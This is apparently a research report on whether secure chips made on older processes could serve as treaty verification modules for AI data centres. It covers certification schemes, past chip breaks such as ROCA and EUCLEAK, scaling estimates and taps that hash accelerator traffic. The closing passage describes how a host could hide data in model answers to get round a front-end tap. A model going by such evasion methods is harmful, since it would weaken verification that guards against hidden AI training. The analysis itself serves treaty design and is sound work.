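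A hardware security module (HSM) is a plug-in card or a box that holds keys for a bank or another large organisation and erases them if it detects tampering. It resembles a verification module more than a smart card or TPM does, because it has its own enclosure and usually sits in a data centre.

| Product | Maker | Published node | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLE 78 smart card chips | Infineon, Germany | 90 nm | Common Criteria EAL5+ or EAL6+, depending on version |
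| SmartMX3 P71 smart card chip | NXP, Netherlands | 40 nm | Common Criteria EAL6+ |
| SLC26P payment chip | Infineon, Germany | 28 nm | EMVCo |
| EFR32MG21B wireless controller with secure storage | Silicon Labs, United States | 40 nm | PSA Certified Level 3 |
| 4769 HSM | IBM, United States | – | FIPS 140-2 Level 4 |
| THD89 smart card chip | Tongxin, China | – | Common Criteria EAL6+, from Spain |
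| CIU9872B_01 smart card chip | CEC Huada, China | – | Common Criteria EAL6+, from the Netherlands |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Nuvoton, Taiwan | – | None announced |

Makers often leave the node out of datasheets and certification papers, which is why some entries are dashes. Other evidence suggests that Chinese makers use mature nodes. Huada and SMIC announced a 55 nm smart card chip with built-in flash in 2014, and Hua Hong's flash lines also make bank card chips.

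### Why they stay on older nodes

A smart card keeps its software in flash memory, which is cheaper and better proven on older processes. A bank card chip must also be very cheap, and its sensors and other analog circuits shrink much less than its logic on a finer node. Contactless cards draw all their power from the reader's radio field, so a process that leaks little current is more useful than a fast one.

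Smart cards have still been moving to smaller nodes. Infineon introduced a 40 nm generation in 2019 (Elektronik Fokus, *Infineon enhances user experience for contactless payments*). Infineon (2022) announced the SLC26P, developed with TSMC, as the first 28 nm smart card chip, and moved to that node partly because foundries were short of capacity at 90, 65 and 40 nm. In 2024, Infineon expected its 28 nm security chips to be in a billion devices by spring 2025. So 28 nm, the smallest flat-transistor node that the United States and China share, is already well tested for this kind of product. However, the companies with that experience are German (Infineon) and Taiwanese (TSMC), and SMIC has not finished its own 28 nm flash process.

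The next OpenTitan design replaces flash and fuses with resistive memory so that manufacturers can use more recent processes. Resistive memory stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance.

### What they can do, and how fast

Small secure elements are slow and have little memory. Infineon's *OPTIGA™ Trust M Datasheet* lists up to 10 kB of user memory and an I2C connection, which typically carries about a million bits a second or less. Chips of this class need roughly 60 milliseconds for a common kind of elliptic-curve signature. A payment card based on the SLC26P completes a whole contactless transaction in 155 milliseconds, according to Silicon Trust's *New controller family TEGRION™ sets the standard for security, efficiency, performance*.

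OpenTitan's first production design, Earl Grey, is larger. It runs at 100 MHz and has 1 MiB of flash, 128 KiB of working memory and 2 KiB of fuses, according to OpenTitan. The fastest connection on its planned successor moves four bits at a time at up to 48 MHz, or 192 million bits a second. HSMs are much faster at signing. Thales, a French company, advertises up to 10,000 RSA signatures a second for its fastest model.

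Even the smart card's speed would be enough for a treaty chip's signatures. A module could collect all the hashes it made in one second, hash that list, and sign only the result. But none of these small chips could take in the traffic to be hashed, because a single data-centre cable can carry hundreds of billions of bits a second. At one 32-byte hash a second, Earl Grey's entire built-in flash would also fill in about nine hours. The months of logs that Petrie and Aarne want would have to go into a separate memory chip, since three months of records would need about 250 MB.

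### OpenTitan and other open chips

OpenTitan is the best existing example of a secure chip whose design outsiders can read. Nuvoton began making production chips in February 2025, according to OpenTitan. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks containing them were on sale. Google also planned to put them in its data centres later that year. More than 275 people have contributed to the code, and the project runs over 40,000 tests on it every night.

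Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan engineering samples and production chips with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and measurements of leakage, assuming a strong attacker with physical access. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* does not give detailed results, so it is hard to know how well the chips withstood the tests. But the test software is public, and a government laboratory could repeat the work. This is an advantage over conventional secure chips, whose evaluation reports are usually confidential.

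*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a research layout for GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process in which the OpenTitan part takes up only 1.7 mm². The researchers changed the memory to fit the available area, so the production chip may be quite different.

Smaller companies sell open designs too. The Czech company Tropic Square offers a secure element with an "openly auditable" design (*TROPIC01 datasheet*, 2025). The Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, uses it alongside a conventional certified chip, so a flaw in one chip need not expose the owner's money. The Baochip-1x, a mostly open chip made at 22 nm, went on sale in 2026. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) reports that the number of memory blocks in infrared pictures of the chip matches the published source code, though a foundry might still hide a few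 dozen bytes by adding a row to an existing block.

### What a Common Criteria evaluation tests

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the protections the maker claims it has. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national body issues the certificate. Evaluation assurance levels, which run from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation was, not how strong the product is. A plus sign after the level means that the maker accepted extra requirements.

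*Certification Report Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.1 with IC Dedicated Software V1.0* (Haak, 2026) describes the evaluation of Huada's chip in unusual detail. Huada, based in Beijing, sponsored the evaluation. The Dutch laboratory SGS Brightsight reviewed the design and spent 29 person-weeks on testing and reporting, and TrustCB, a private company working with the Dutch interior ministry, issued the certificate. The evaluators spent 58% of the time on leakage through side channels such as power use, and 34% on disturbing the chip, including attempts to extract keys that way. They spent 4% each, or a little over one person-week, on direct physical attacks and the random-number generator. They found no exploitable weakness.

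That is a serious test against a skilled thief, but a treaty would need more because a state could spend years on physical attacks. The evaluators also relied on seven existing audit reports instead of visiting any of the sites that develop and produce the chip.

The larger gap is that the seven threats listed in Tongxin Microelectronics' *THD89 Secure Microcontroller version 1.0 Security Target Lite* (2025) do not include a manufacturer deliberately adding a trojan. The threats come from a standard European profile for security chips and include leakage, probing, manipulation and poor random numbers. The evaluators might notice a trojan while reviewing the design, but the scheme does not require them to take finished chips apart and compare every gate with the layout.

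### FIPS 140-3 and China's scheme

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited private laboratories do the testing, and the two governments issue the certificates. The laboratories check that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself and protects its keys. At the higher of its four levels, the module must also respond to tampering. The laboratories do much less open-ended searching for attacks than they would in a high-level Common Criteria evaluation. (Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2, such as that of IBM's HSM, were due to lose active status in September 2026.)

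China has its own certification system, in which the State Cryptography Administration oversees commercial cryptography and approved laboratories test chips against a Chinese standard with three security levels. A separate government centre issues EAL certificates under a national version of Common Criteria. The cryptographic tests use Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Huada's chip contains these algorithms, but the Dutch evaluation did not cover them (sec-certs' *Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.1 with IC Dedicated Software V1.0*). The Spanish evaluation of Tongxin's THD89 also left out the chip's circuit for Chinese algorithms.

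A treaty chip might therefore need both sets of algorithms if each government insisted on its own. Supporting both hash functions would take fairly little extra circuitry, because SM3 is similar in structure to the American SHA-256.

### Does any state accept a rival's certificate?

The United States and China do not recognise each other's certificates for secure chips. The United States belongs to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but China does not. Haak notes that recognition across all members stops at roughly EAL2, well below the level of a bank card chip. Greece and Turkey are both members, so Greece formally recognises Turkish certificates up to that level. European states recognise higher levels for some kinds of product under a separate agreement.

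However, Western bodies do evaluate Chinese chips. In 2018 a Tongxin chip became the first Chinese design with an EAL5+ certificate recognised across that European group, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Applus+ evaluates security of new TMC chip under Common Criteria EAL5+*. In 2025 Spain's Centro Criptológico Nacional, which is part of the country's intelligence service, certified the THD89 at EAL6+ (BOE, 2025). So a Chinese company has let a NATO member's intelligence service certify one of its security chips, presumably to reach foreign customers. Spain did not accept a Chinese certificate by doing this, and nothing obliges its government to use the chip.

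The payment industry has the closest thing to a shared evaluation. Six card networks, including the American companies Visa and Mastercard and China's UnionPay, own EMVCo, which approves chips for bank cards. This suggests that American and Chinese organisations can agree on test methods and laboratories when both benefit. But a bad treaty chip could hide a banned training run, which is more serious than a financial loss that card networks could partly recover.

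### Certified chips that failed

In February 2010, the American security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had extracted secrets from an Infineon TPM by getting past the chip's protective mesh and reading data from its internal wires. The work took about six months and used up several chips, which would be no obstacle to a state.

The flaw known as ROCA was much worse because an attacker didn't need the chip. In October 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported that Infineon's software library chose the prime numbers for RSA keys from far too small a set. Anyone with the public key could work out the private key, which the team estimated would cost at most about $40,000 for a common key length. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012. It affected TPMs and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia suspended the cards'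 certificates that November.

In 2019, another team found that the time a TPM from STMicroelectronics took to sign varied slightly with a secret number. The chip had an EAL4+ certificate, but the researchers could recover the key from these times without opening it. STMicroelectronics corrected the firmware.

Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's cryptographic library, in September 2024. One step of the library's signature calculation took a varying amount of time, and an attacker could recover the key by measuring this variation through the chip's radio emissions. The attack required physical access and about €11,000 of equipment. Roche reported that the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certifications. Owners of affected YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to computers, could not update the firmware,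 so they had to replace the device to remove the flaw.

Some failures involve no attacker. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues note in *A Touch of Evil* (2017) that chips with defective random-number generators have reached production.

Of the three flaws found since 2017, two were in a library that Infineon used across many products, and the third was in firmware. None came from the process node, so making the same chips at 7 nm would not have removed them. For a treaty, ROCA is the most worrying precedent, because a similar flaw would let a host forge reports from every module without opening one. If each module contains a chip from each side, the United States and China should also write their signing software separately, so that one flaw does not expose both chips.

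The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK are also a reason to publish the code. Publication would not guarantee that anyone found such a flaw, but it would let people without a contract with the manufacturer look for one.

### How far the evidence applies to a treaty

Like a dishonest cardholder, a host state holds the chip and would gain from copying its key or making it sign something false. The success of bank cards is therefore useful evidence about a treaty chip, but banks have an easier job. They can block a stolen card, limit each payment and absorb some fraud, so breaking one card is rarely worth months of laboratory work.

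Satellite television is a closer comparison, because someone who broke one card could make a lot of money selling copies. Pirates defeated several generations of smart cards from the American broadcaster DirecTV, which had to keep replacing them. A verifying state should expect to replace its chips too, and would face a better-funded attacker.

Existing products provide much less evidence about the risks the host fears. A bank chooses its chip supplier and can sue it, while the cardholder has little to lose if the chip leaks information to the bank. A host state has a great deal to lose from a leak, and certificates do not show whether the other side's chip contains a trojan. Finding out would require inspecting the design, layout and silicon, which certification schemes do not do.

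TPMs are the one product class with a history of this kind of suspicion. China was unwilling to depend on the early, American-led TPM standard, so it developed its own equivalent in the 2000s, with Chinese algorithms. The later TPM 2.0 standard allows both Chinese and Western algorithms, and the Chinese company Nations Technologies sells chips that follow it. Rival blocs can therefore each build their own chips to a common specification. But computer makers can avoid a rival country's TPMs, whereas a treaty module would put the rival's chip inside the host's data centre.

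## Area, power and clock speed on older nodes

A small security controller takes up about 14 times as much silicon at 180 nm as at 28 nm and uses about 28 times as much power for the same work. Both versions are tiny compared with an AI accelerator. The extra area and power become a serious problem when the treaty chip has to repeat part of the accelerator's computation or needs several megabytes of working memory.

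### The basic relations

The area of a gate depends on how closely the factory can place wires. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, which describes models behind the chip industry's roadmap, treats the area of a gate or a memory bit as *kh*², where *h* is half the centre-to-centre distance between the closest wires and *k* is a constant for each type of circuit. That distance is 500 nm at the 180 nm node and 90 nm at the 28 nm node. For a simple gate, published densities imply a *k* of about 150 at 180 nm and 130 at 28 nm, so the rule is fairly accurate across the whole mature range.

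Switching the gates takes dynamic power:

*P* = *aCV*²*f*

- *a* is the share of the circuit that switches in an average clock cycle
- *C* is the total capacitance, the amount of charge that the gates and wires hold per volt
- *V* is the supply voltage
- *f* is the clock frequency.

Older nodes have a larger *C* because their transistors and wires are bigger, and they usually have a higher *V*. A typical 180 nm chip runs at 1.8 volts, while CMC's *TSMC 28 nm CMOS Process Technology (HPC+RF)* lists 0.9 volts for the core of a 28 nm chip. Because *V* is squared in the formula, doubling the voltage alone makes a fourfold difference.

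A gate's delay is roughly *CV*/*I*, where *I* is the current its transistors can supply. If the longest path between two registers passes through *n* gates, each with delay *t*, the clock can run no faster than 1/(*nt*).

Leakage adds *NI*ₗ*V* to the chip's power consumption, where *N* is the number of gates and *I*ₗ is the current that each one leaks. The chip draws this power even when idle.

### Where simple scaling fails

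Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could shrink every dimension and the voltage by 30% per generation. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), this halved a circuit's area and power and cut its delay by 30%. But a lower supply voltage requires transistors that turn on at a lower voltage, and these leak far more current. Voltages therefore stopped falling as fast as dimensions.

Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, fitted curves to Intel's published data to measure how area, delay and energy change between nodes. From 130 to 45 nm, the traditional scaling rules predict that area falls by a factor of 8.3, delay by 2.9 and energy per operation by 24. In the fitted model, area also falls by 8.3, but delay falls by only 2.4 and energy by only 4.

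Engineers often use an earlier set of equations from *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017). The equations estimate delay and energy from the node and the supply voltage, using coefficients from simulations. This method and the newer one by Sarangi and Baas disagree widely about area on newer nodes, though the dispute barely affects mature ones. From 130 to 7 nm, the older method estimates that a circuit's area shrinks 110-fold, and the newer one estimates 755-fold. Sarangi and Baas defend their figure, but it is an extrapolation. TSMC's 7 nm process holds roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre. At four transistors per gate, that is about 115 times the density of a 130 nm process, which favours the older estimate.

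Memory shrank about as much as logic between 180 and 28 nm, then stalled on the newest nodes. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that a memory cell on one of TSMC's 3 nm processes is the same size as on its 5 nm process, at 0.021 square micrometres. The cell on TSMC's 2 nm process is smaller, at 0.0175 square micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

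Analog circuits are the bigger exception for a treaty chip. Loke, Nallapati and colleagues (2018) list those a phone processor needs, including clock generators, voltage regulators and protection against static electricity. A treaty chip needs most of these too. It also needs connection pads large enough for a packaging machine to attach wires, whatever the size of the transistors.

### A security controller at every node

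Suppose the controller has 500,000 gates, where a gate means the area of a two-input NAND. The processor core takes 50,000, the cryptographic engines take 350,000, and the buses, timers and interfaces take 100,000. The controller has 256 KB of working memory and keeps its software in a separate flash chip.

*Selection of standard cell library densities* gives about 105,000 gates per square millimetre at 180 nm, 195,000 at 130 nm and 400,000 at 90 nm. TSMC (2009) reported 3.9 million at 28 nm. *A highly manufacturable 28nm CMOS low power platform technology* (Wu, Liaw and colleagues) puts the 28 nm density at 2.3 times that of 45 nm, and DV Hardware reports a 2.35-fold gain from 65 to 40 nm. Dividing 3.9 million by both ratios gives about 720,000 at 65 nm. All these figures assume that gates fill the whole area, but the estimate below assumes they fill 70% of it.

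TSMC's 28 nm memory cell measures 0.127 µm². Cells at 65 nm measured about 0.5 µm², half the 90 nm size, according to WikiChip. Typical cells were about 2.4 µm² at 130 nm and 4.7 µm² at 180 nm. The circuits around the cells add 50% to the area of the cells, judging by the cell sizes and overall densities of TSMC's newest processes. The area estimates allow 1 mm² for analog circuits and pads at every node, which is a guess.

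The clock estimates start from Arm's Cortex-M0 processor core, which Arm rates at 268 MHz on a 90 nm process. Estimates for the other nodes use the delay trend from Sarangi and Baas, and a 20% gain from 40 to 28 nm that TechInsights' *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology* attributes to TSMC.

The power estimates start from 20 milliwatts at 65 nm and 100 MHz with the cryptographic engines running. Sarangi and Baas's energy trend covers 130 to 45 nm, and TSMC claimed a further saving of 30 to 50% at 28 nm. The 180 nm estimate is based on the same Arm core, which used 85 microwatts per megahertz in Arm's 180 nm version and 12.5 at 90 nm.

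| | 180 nm | 130 nm | 90 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (mm²) | 6.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Memory (mm²) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Analog and pads (mm²) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole die (mm²) | 22.6 | 12.2 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Highest clock (MHz) | 150 | 200 | 270 | 360 | 580 | over 1,000 |
| Power at 100 MHz (milliwatts) | 220 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 8 | about 1 |

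Memory takes up about two-thirds of the die at 180 nm and remains the largest block down to 65 nm. At 28 nm, the analog circuits and pads take up more than half the die. Moving the controller from 28 to 5 nm would shrink its logic area ninefold but the die area by only about a third.

### Comparison with real chips

Yang and colleagues' 65 nm OR1200 processor, with 128 KB of memory, had a die area of 2.1 mm², and the same method predicts about 1.9 mm². For the RP2040, Raspberry Pi's 40 nm microcontroller with 264 KB of memory, it predicts about 2 mm², its actual size. This suggests that 1 mm² is a reasonable allowance for analog circuits and pads, at least on these two nodes. HEP's 130 nm security module was also mostly memory.

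The OR1200 chip drew up to 24 milliwatts at about 250 MHz, or roughly 10 milliwatts per 100 MHz. The controller estimate is twice that because its cryptographic engines would be running too. According to the chip distributor EBV, a commercial microcontroller with 1 MB of memory uses 104 microwatts per megahertz when running from its cache, which is also about 10 milliwatts at 100 MHz, though EBV does not give the process node.

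The clock row is the least reliable. Arm rates the Cortex-M0 at 280 MHz on a 40 nm process, hardly faster than at 90 nm, though the core takes a quarter of the area and less than half the power. Both are low-power processes, so the foundry probably gave up speed to limit leakage. The retroSoC chips from the Chinese Academy of Sciences run faster at 110 nm than at 55 nm. At the modest speeds a controller needs, the choice of transistors and the designers' effort can affect clock speed more than the node does.

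### When the chip is mostly idle

An older process can use less energy if the chip spends nearly all its time waiting. SkyWater gives a leakage of 0.86 nanoamps per thousand gates at room temperature for one of its 130 nm libraries, so the controller's 500,000 gates would leak less than 1 microwatt. If each gate in a fast 28 nm library leaked a plausible 1 nanoamp, the same logic would leak 450 microwatts.

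SkyWater's 130 nm cells run at 1.8 volts instead of the 1.2 volts common at that node, so a busy controller built with them would draw about 110 milliwatts, compared with 8 milliwatts at 28 nm. The 130 nm chip would use less energy overall only if it worked for less than about 15 seconds an hour, and a module that hashes traffic would work all day.

Leakage matters more for tamper sensors that run on a battery. A small 3 watt-hour battery could supply 450 microwatts for about nine months, or 1 microwatt for longer than its shelf life. Designers at 28 nm can avoid most of the problem by using slower transistors and cutting power to everything except the sensors and the key memory. A microcontroller in Electronics Datasheets draws 0.65 microamps in hibernation, though its node is not public.

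### The penalty next to an accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell has about 1,600 mm² of silicon in two dies, made on a 5 nm-class process, and can use 1,200 watts. At 28 nm, the controller's die would equal 0.1% of that area and use 0.0007% of that power. At 180 nm, it would equal 1.4% of the area and use 0.02% of the power. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each with its own 180 nm controller, would use an extra 22 kilowatts on top of 120 megawatts, which is too little to be a reason to reject a treaty.

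A chip that has to do an accelerator's work needs much more area and power. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can double-check one of Blackwell's 192 processing blocks. Each block takes roughly 8 mm² and 6 watts. At 28 nm, the same logic would take about 70 mm², and the chip would need more than three copies of it to make up for the slower clock, for a total of some 240 mm². If each operation takes eight times as much energy as at 5 nm, the chip would draw about 50 watts. A foundry could make a chip this large and hot.

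At 180 nm, the same job would need about 36,000 mm² of silicon. A factory can print a chip of at most about 858 mm², so the checker would need about 40 chips of that size. Together they would draw about 1,400 watts, more than the accelerator they were checking. These numbers are rough, but no plausible correction would make 180 nm practical if the checker has to keep up with the accelerator.

### Why designers often choose 28 nm

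For products that sell in large numbers, 28 nm provides a lot of circuitry for the money without the cost of the newest equipment. Huang, on bunniestudios, calls 22 and 28 nm the "sweet spot" for cost per transistor, if the customer can afford the masks. Newer nodes can still be cheaper per transistor, and SemiAnalysis calculated an improvement of about 15% for one version of TSMC's 3 nm technology. The controller would gain little from this because most of its 28 nm die is analog circuits and pads. TSMC's 22 nm process uses only 10% less area than its 28 nm process.

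Flashbots estimates that a chip made at 130 nm can cost 20 times as much as the same chip made at 28 nm, with power or speed five to ten times worse. The power figure agrees with the table. The cost figure fits a chip made almost entirely of logic, because gates are 20 times denser at 28 nm. The controller's die, however, is less than eight times larger at 130 nm.

A treaty might also order too few chips for 28 nm to be cheaper. One reader of Huang's article puts a 180 nm mask set at under $90,000. If a 28 nm mask set costs $1.5 million, a 28 nm wafer $2,000 and an 8-inch 180 nm wafer $600, a million controllers would need about 28 wafers at 28 nm and 870 at 180 nm. Masks and wafers together would cost about $1.6 million at 28 nm and $0.6 million at 180 nm. 28 nm would become cheaper at around three million chips. Both totals are small next to the cost of designing a secure chip. Cramium,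 the start-up Huang was advising, expected to spend more than $20 million to get its 22 nm chip into production.

The better argument for using 28 nm in a treaty is that more circuitry fits on the chip. If working memory were increased from 256 KB to 2 MB, it would take up about 118 mm² at 180 nm but only 3 mm² at 28 nm. Designers could use the extra room to store more records on the chip, duplicate critical circuits to protect against laser attacks, or add engines for both countries' algorithms. The higher clock speed at 28 nm also helps with fast network links.

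### What 130 and 180 nm offer

For the price of one 28 nm mask set, the parties could buy masks for about 16 versions of the chip at 180 nm, so they could afford to correct mistakes. They could build a prototype, let both sides attack it, fix the design and start again. At 130 and 180 nm they could also use open process kits and dry lithography, and inspectors would get clearer images of the chip.

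Huang argues that 90 to 180 nm chips have too little memory for a complete security application and are too slow for the newest cryptography, such as signatures designed to resist quantum computers. One of his readers replied that the memory limit comes from free production runs, which give each design only about 10 mm². The reader is right that a paying customer can have a much larger die. The 130 nm controller would need 12.2 mm², which is slightly too large for a free run but ordinary for a commercial chip.

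Speed is not much of an obstacle for signatures either. Small Arm processors take several million clock cycles to compute a common quantum-resistant signature, or less than a tenth of a second at 100 MHz. That would be too slow for a busy server, but a treaty module could sign just one summary per second.

Of the two older nodes, 130 nm is usually the better choice. It nearly halves the controller's die area and normally cuts its power by about three-quarters. On SkyWater's process, the higher voltage would limit the power saving to about half.

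## Matching the data rates of AI accelerators

A treaty chip on a mature node can hash everything a group of accelerators sends outside the group, but it can't record the traffic between accelerators at full speed. The main obstacle is the circuit that receives the data, because the hashing logic would fit on a single chip at any node from 130 to 28 nm.

### How fast the data moves

Nvidia's current accelerator, Rubin, comes in racks of 72. According to Nvidia, each one exchanges 19.2 terabytes a second with its own memory and 3 terabytes a second with the other accelerators in its rack, over copper links called NVLink. An earlier Nvidia technical description gave 22 and 3.6 terabytes a second. NVLink figures normally count both directions, as Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* notes for the previous generation. A tap on one accelerator's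 NVLink connections would therefore have to handle about 12 trillion bits a second (12 Tb/s) each way.

The cluster network, which joins the racks, carries 1.8 Tb/s each way for every Rubin. Most of that goes through a network card rated at 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator. The previous generation's card ran at half that speed, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026).

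Google's chips are in a similar range. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a memory rate of 6.5 terabytes per second for the training version. The training version's network can link 134,000 chips and carry 47,000 terabits per second (Tb/s) between the two halves of the cluster, or about 0.35 Tb/s per chip.

The front-end link, which connects the data centre to its users, is far slower. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, all answering chat requests, would send 0.32 Tb/s in total. Most of that is overhead, since each token (a word or word fragment) travels in a message of about 200 bytes.

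| Path | Rate | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of one Rubin | 154 Tb/s, both ways together | Model weights and intermediate results |
| NVLink, one Rubin | 12 Tb/s each way | Parts of a computation shared within a rack |
| Cluster network, one Rubin | 1.8 Tb/s each way | Training updates and other data between racks |
| One network cable | 0.8 Tb/s each way | A share of the cluster traffic |
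| Front end, 100,000 Hoppers | 0.32 Tb/s outward | Answers to users |

### How many hashing engines a cable needs

SHA-256 takes data in blocks of 512 bits and mixes each block in 64 rounds. An engine that performs one round per clock cycle needs 64 cycles per block, so it processes 8 bits per cycle. At 500 MHz it hashes 4 Gb/s, so hashing all the traffic on an 800 Gb/s cable takes 200 engines, or 1,000 if they run at 100 MHz.

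The engines can't split one long message between them, because SHA-256 uses the result of each block as an input to the next. Tree hashing avoids this problem by cutting the traffic into chunks of, say, 4,096 bytes, so that each engine can hash a different chunk. The chip then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every bit of the traffic.

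One second of traffic on an 800 Gb/s cable fills about 24 million chunks, which makes a tree of 25 levels. To prove later that a chunk belongs to the record, the host supplies the chunk and 25 neighbouring hashes totalling 800 bytes. The tree adds about 5% to the work. Designers should start chunks and pairs of hashes with different marker bytes, so that a host can't later pass off a pair as a chunk of data.

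The chip also has to buffer the chunks. Each arrives in 41 nanoseconds, but an engine running at 500 MHz takes about 8 microseconds to hash it, so 200 engines need roughly 0.8 MB of buffer memory. The chip can avoid most of this by assigning 512-bit blocks to the engines in turn, so that each engine hashes every 200th block.

Satoh and Inoue of IBM published a 130 nm design for a SHA-256 engine in 2005. It had about 15,300 gates, ran at 333 MHz and took 72 cycles per block. The table's estimates are based on 20,000 gates per engine, which leaves room for buffers and control, with conservative clock speeds and the same gate densities as the security controller estimate.

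Bitcoin mining chips are a good guide to the power that hashing needs because they do almost nothing except SHA-256. The Block Erupter, a 130 nm miner, made about 333 million attempts a second on 2.5 watts, and each attempt hashes roughly two SHA-256 blocks. At that efficiency, hashing 800 Gb/s would take about 6 watts. The other power figures assume that power changes between nodes as it does for the controller.

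| Node | Clock (MHz) | Engines for 800 Gb/s | Area (mm²) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 200 | 500 | 73 | 6 |
| 65 nm | 300 | 334 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 40 nm | 400 | 250 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 28 nm | 500 | 200 | 1.5 | 1 |

A foundry could make any of these. At 28 nm, the engines for one direction of a Rubin's NVLink traffic would cover about 22 mm² and draw 15 watts. A circuit to hash all of the Rubin's memory traffic would be large but possible to make, at about 280 mm² and 190 watts.

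SHA-3, a different hash function, would need fewer engines. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a SHA-3 engine that reaches about 34 Gb/s on a 28 nm reprogrammable chip (FPGA), so 24 of them could keep up with an 800 Gb/s cable.

### The serial interface is the bottleneck

A SerDes circuit has to receive the bits before the chip can hash them. An 800 Gb/s cable typically has eight lanes of about 100 Gb/s, or four of about 200 Gb/s. Each lane needs a receiver that can run at the lane's full speed. Several slow receivers can't share a fast lane unless a fast chip first splits its signal into slower ones.

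FPGAs are a convenient guide to what finished products can do because their makers publish both the node and the lane speed. The laboratory column gives the fastest complete transceivers or, where marked, transmitters alone, which are easier to build.

| Node | FPGA product, per lane | Laboratory chip, per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 3 Gb/s (Xilinx Virtex-II Pro) | 40 Gb/s |
| 65 nm | 6.5 Gb/s (Xilinx Virtex-5) | 60 Gb/s (transmitter) |
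| 40 nm | 11 Gb/s (Altera Stratix IV) | 56 Gb/s; 112 Gb/s (transmitter) |
| 28 nm | 28 Gb/s (Altera Stratix V) | 112 Gb/s; 200 Gb/s (transmitter) |

Specialised network chips have reached about 50 Gb/s per lane at 28 nm, somewhat faster than FPGAs. But 800 Gb/s cables require at least twice that rate per lane.

The 112 Gb/s transceiver at 28 nm is the most encouraging result for a treaty. A group at Peking University presented it in 2022, so at least one likely party has this expertise domestically. It used about 0.26 watts per lane, so eight lanes would draw about 2 watts, twice as much as the 28 nm hashing engines they connect to. But it was a test chip, and much work remains to turn it into a product that works for years in a hot data centre. A SerDes is also largely analog, so the United States and China would each have to design their own version.

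### Why an optical receiver is hard to trust

Longer cables carry light through glass fibre, which makes them easier to tap. A passive splitter diverts 5 or 10% of the light to the module and lets the rest continue, but the diverted signal is weak. Cankaya calculates that a 10% split at 100 Gb/s per lane gives the module 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, and a good laboratory receiver needs about 0.11 milliwatts. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the best receiver he found needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the tap would almost certainly need an amplifier.

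The signal is also distorted, because neighbouring pulses blur into each other. Lanes at these speeds use four brightness levels, so each pulse carries two bits. A signal processor measures the light tens of billions of times a second, removes the blur, identifies each pulse's level and corrects the remaining errors. Commercial versions are proprietary chips with their own firmware. Recent ones are made on 5 or 3 nm processes, so inspectors can't image them nearly as well as a 28 nm chip.

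A treaty chip placed behind such a processor would hash whatever the processor passed on. A trojan in the processor could drop any packet with a secret mark and count it as a transmission error. The treaty chip would then sign a correct hash of an incomplete record. The parties could avoid this processor by running the tapped cable at 10 or 25 Gb/s per lane with only two light levels, which requires a much simpler receiver. Those speeds are realistic for the front end but would severely slow the cluster network.

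Copper links are harder to tap, because the tap has to receive the whole signal and send it on again. Cankaya notes that a receiver for the newest copper links may have to recover a signal with only about 1/30,000 of its original power. The tap could be built into the switch chip or into a signal-boosting chip along the cable, but either would need the vendor's cooperation. He expects a tap to need at least a year of development before anyone could manufacture it. Until then, a treaty chip effectively can't monitor traffic inside a copper-linked rack.

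### Tapping only the front-end link

Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Hopper accelerators sends out about 0.77 Gb/s when busy answering users. A single SHA-256 engine can hash data at that rate, even at 130 nm. The estimate leaves out file transfers, maintenance traffic and anything else that isn't a chat answer. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the module would need a 28 nm chip with several fast lanes, but by Cankaya's estimate the hardware would still cost about 0.01% as much as the data centre.

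Front-end cables often run at 100 Gb/s or more even when they carry almost no data, and the receiver has to match the cable's speed. To address this, a treaty could require a separate 10 Gb/s port for each unit of 256 accelerators. On the Hopper estimate, that port would be more than 90% idle.

A front-end tap doesn't show what the accelerators compute. Cankaya and colleagues present it as a way to stop the results of a secret job from leaving, and they accept that the host could hide instructions in ordinary-looking prompts. The host could also hide data in the answers. Because of rounding differences, rerunning the model may not reproduce every token exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance lets the host hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits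 a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

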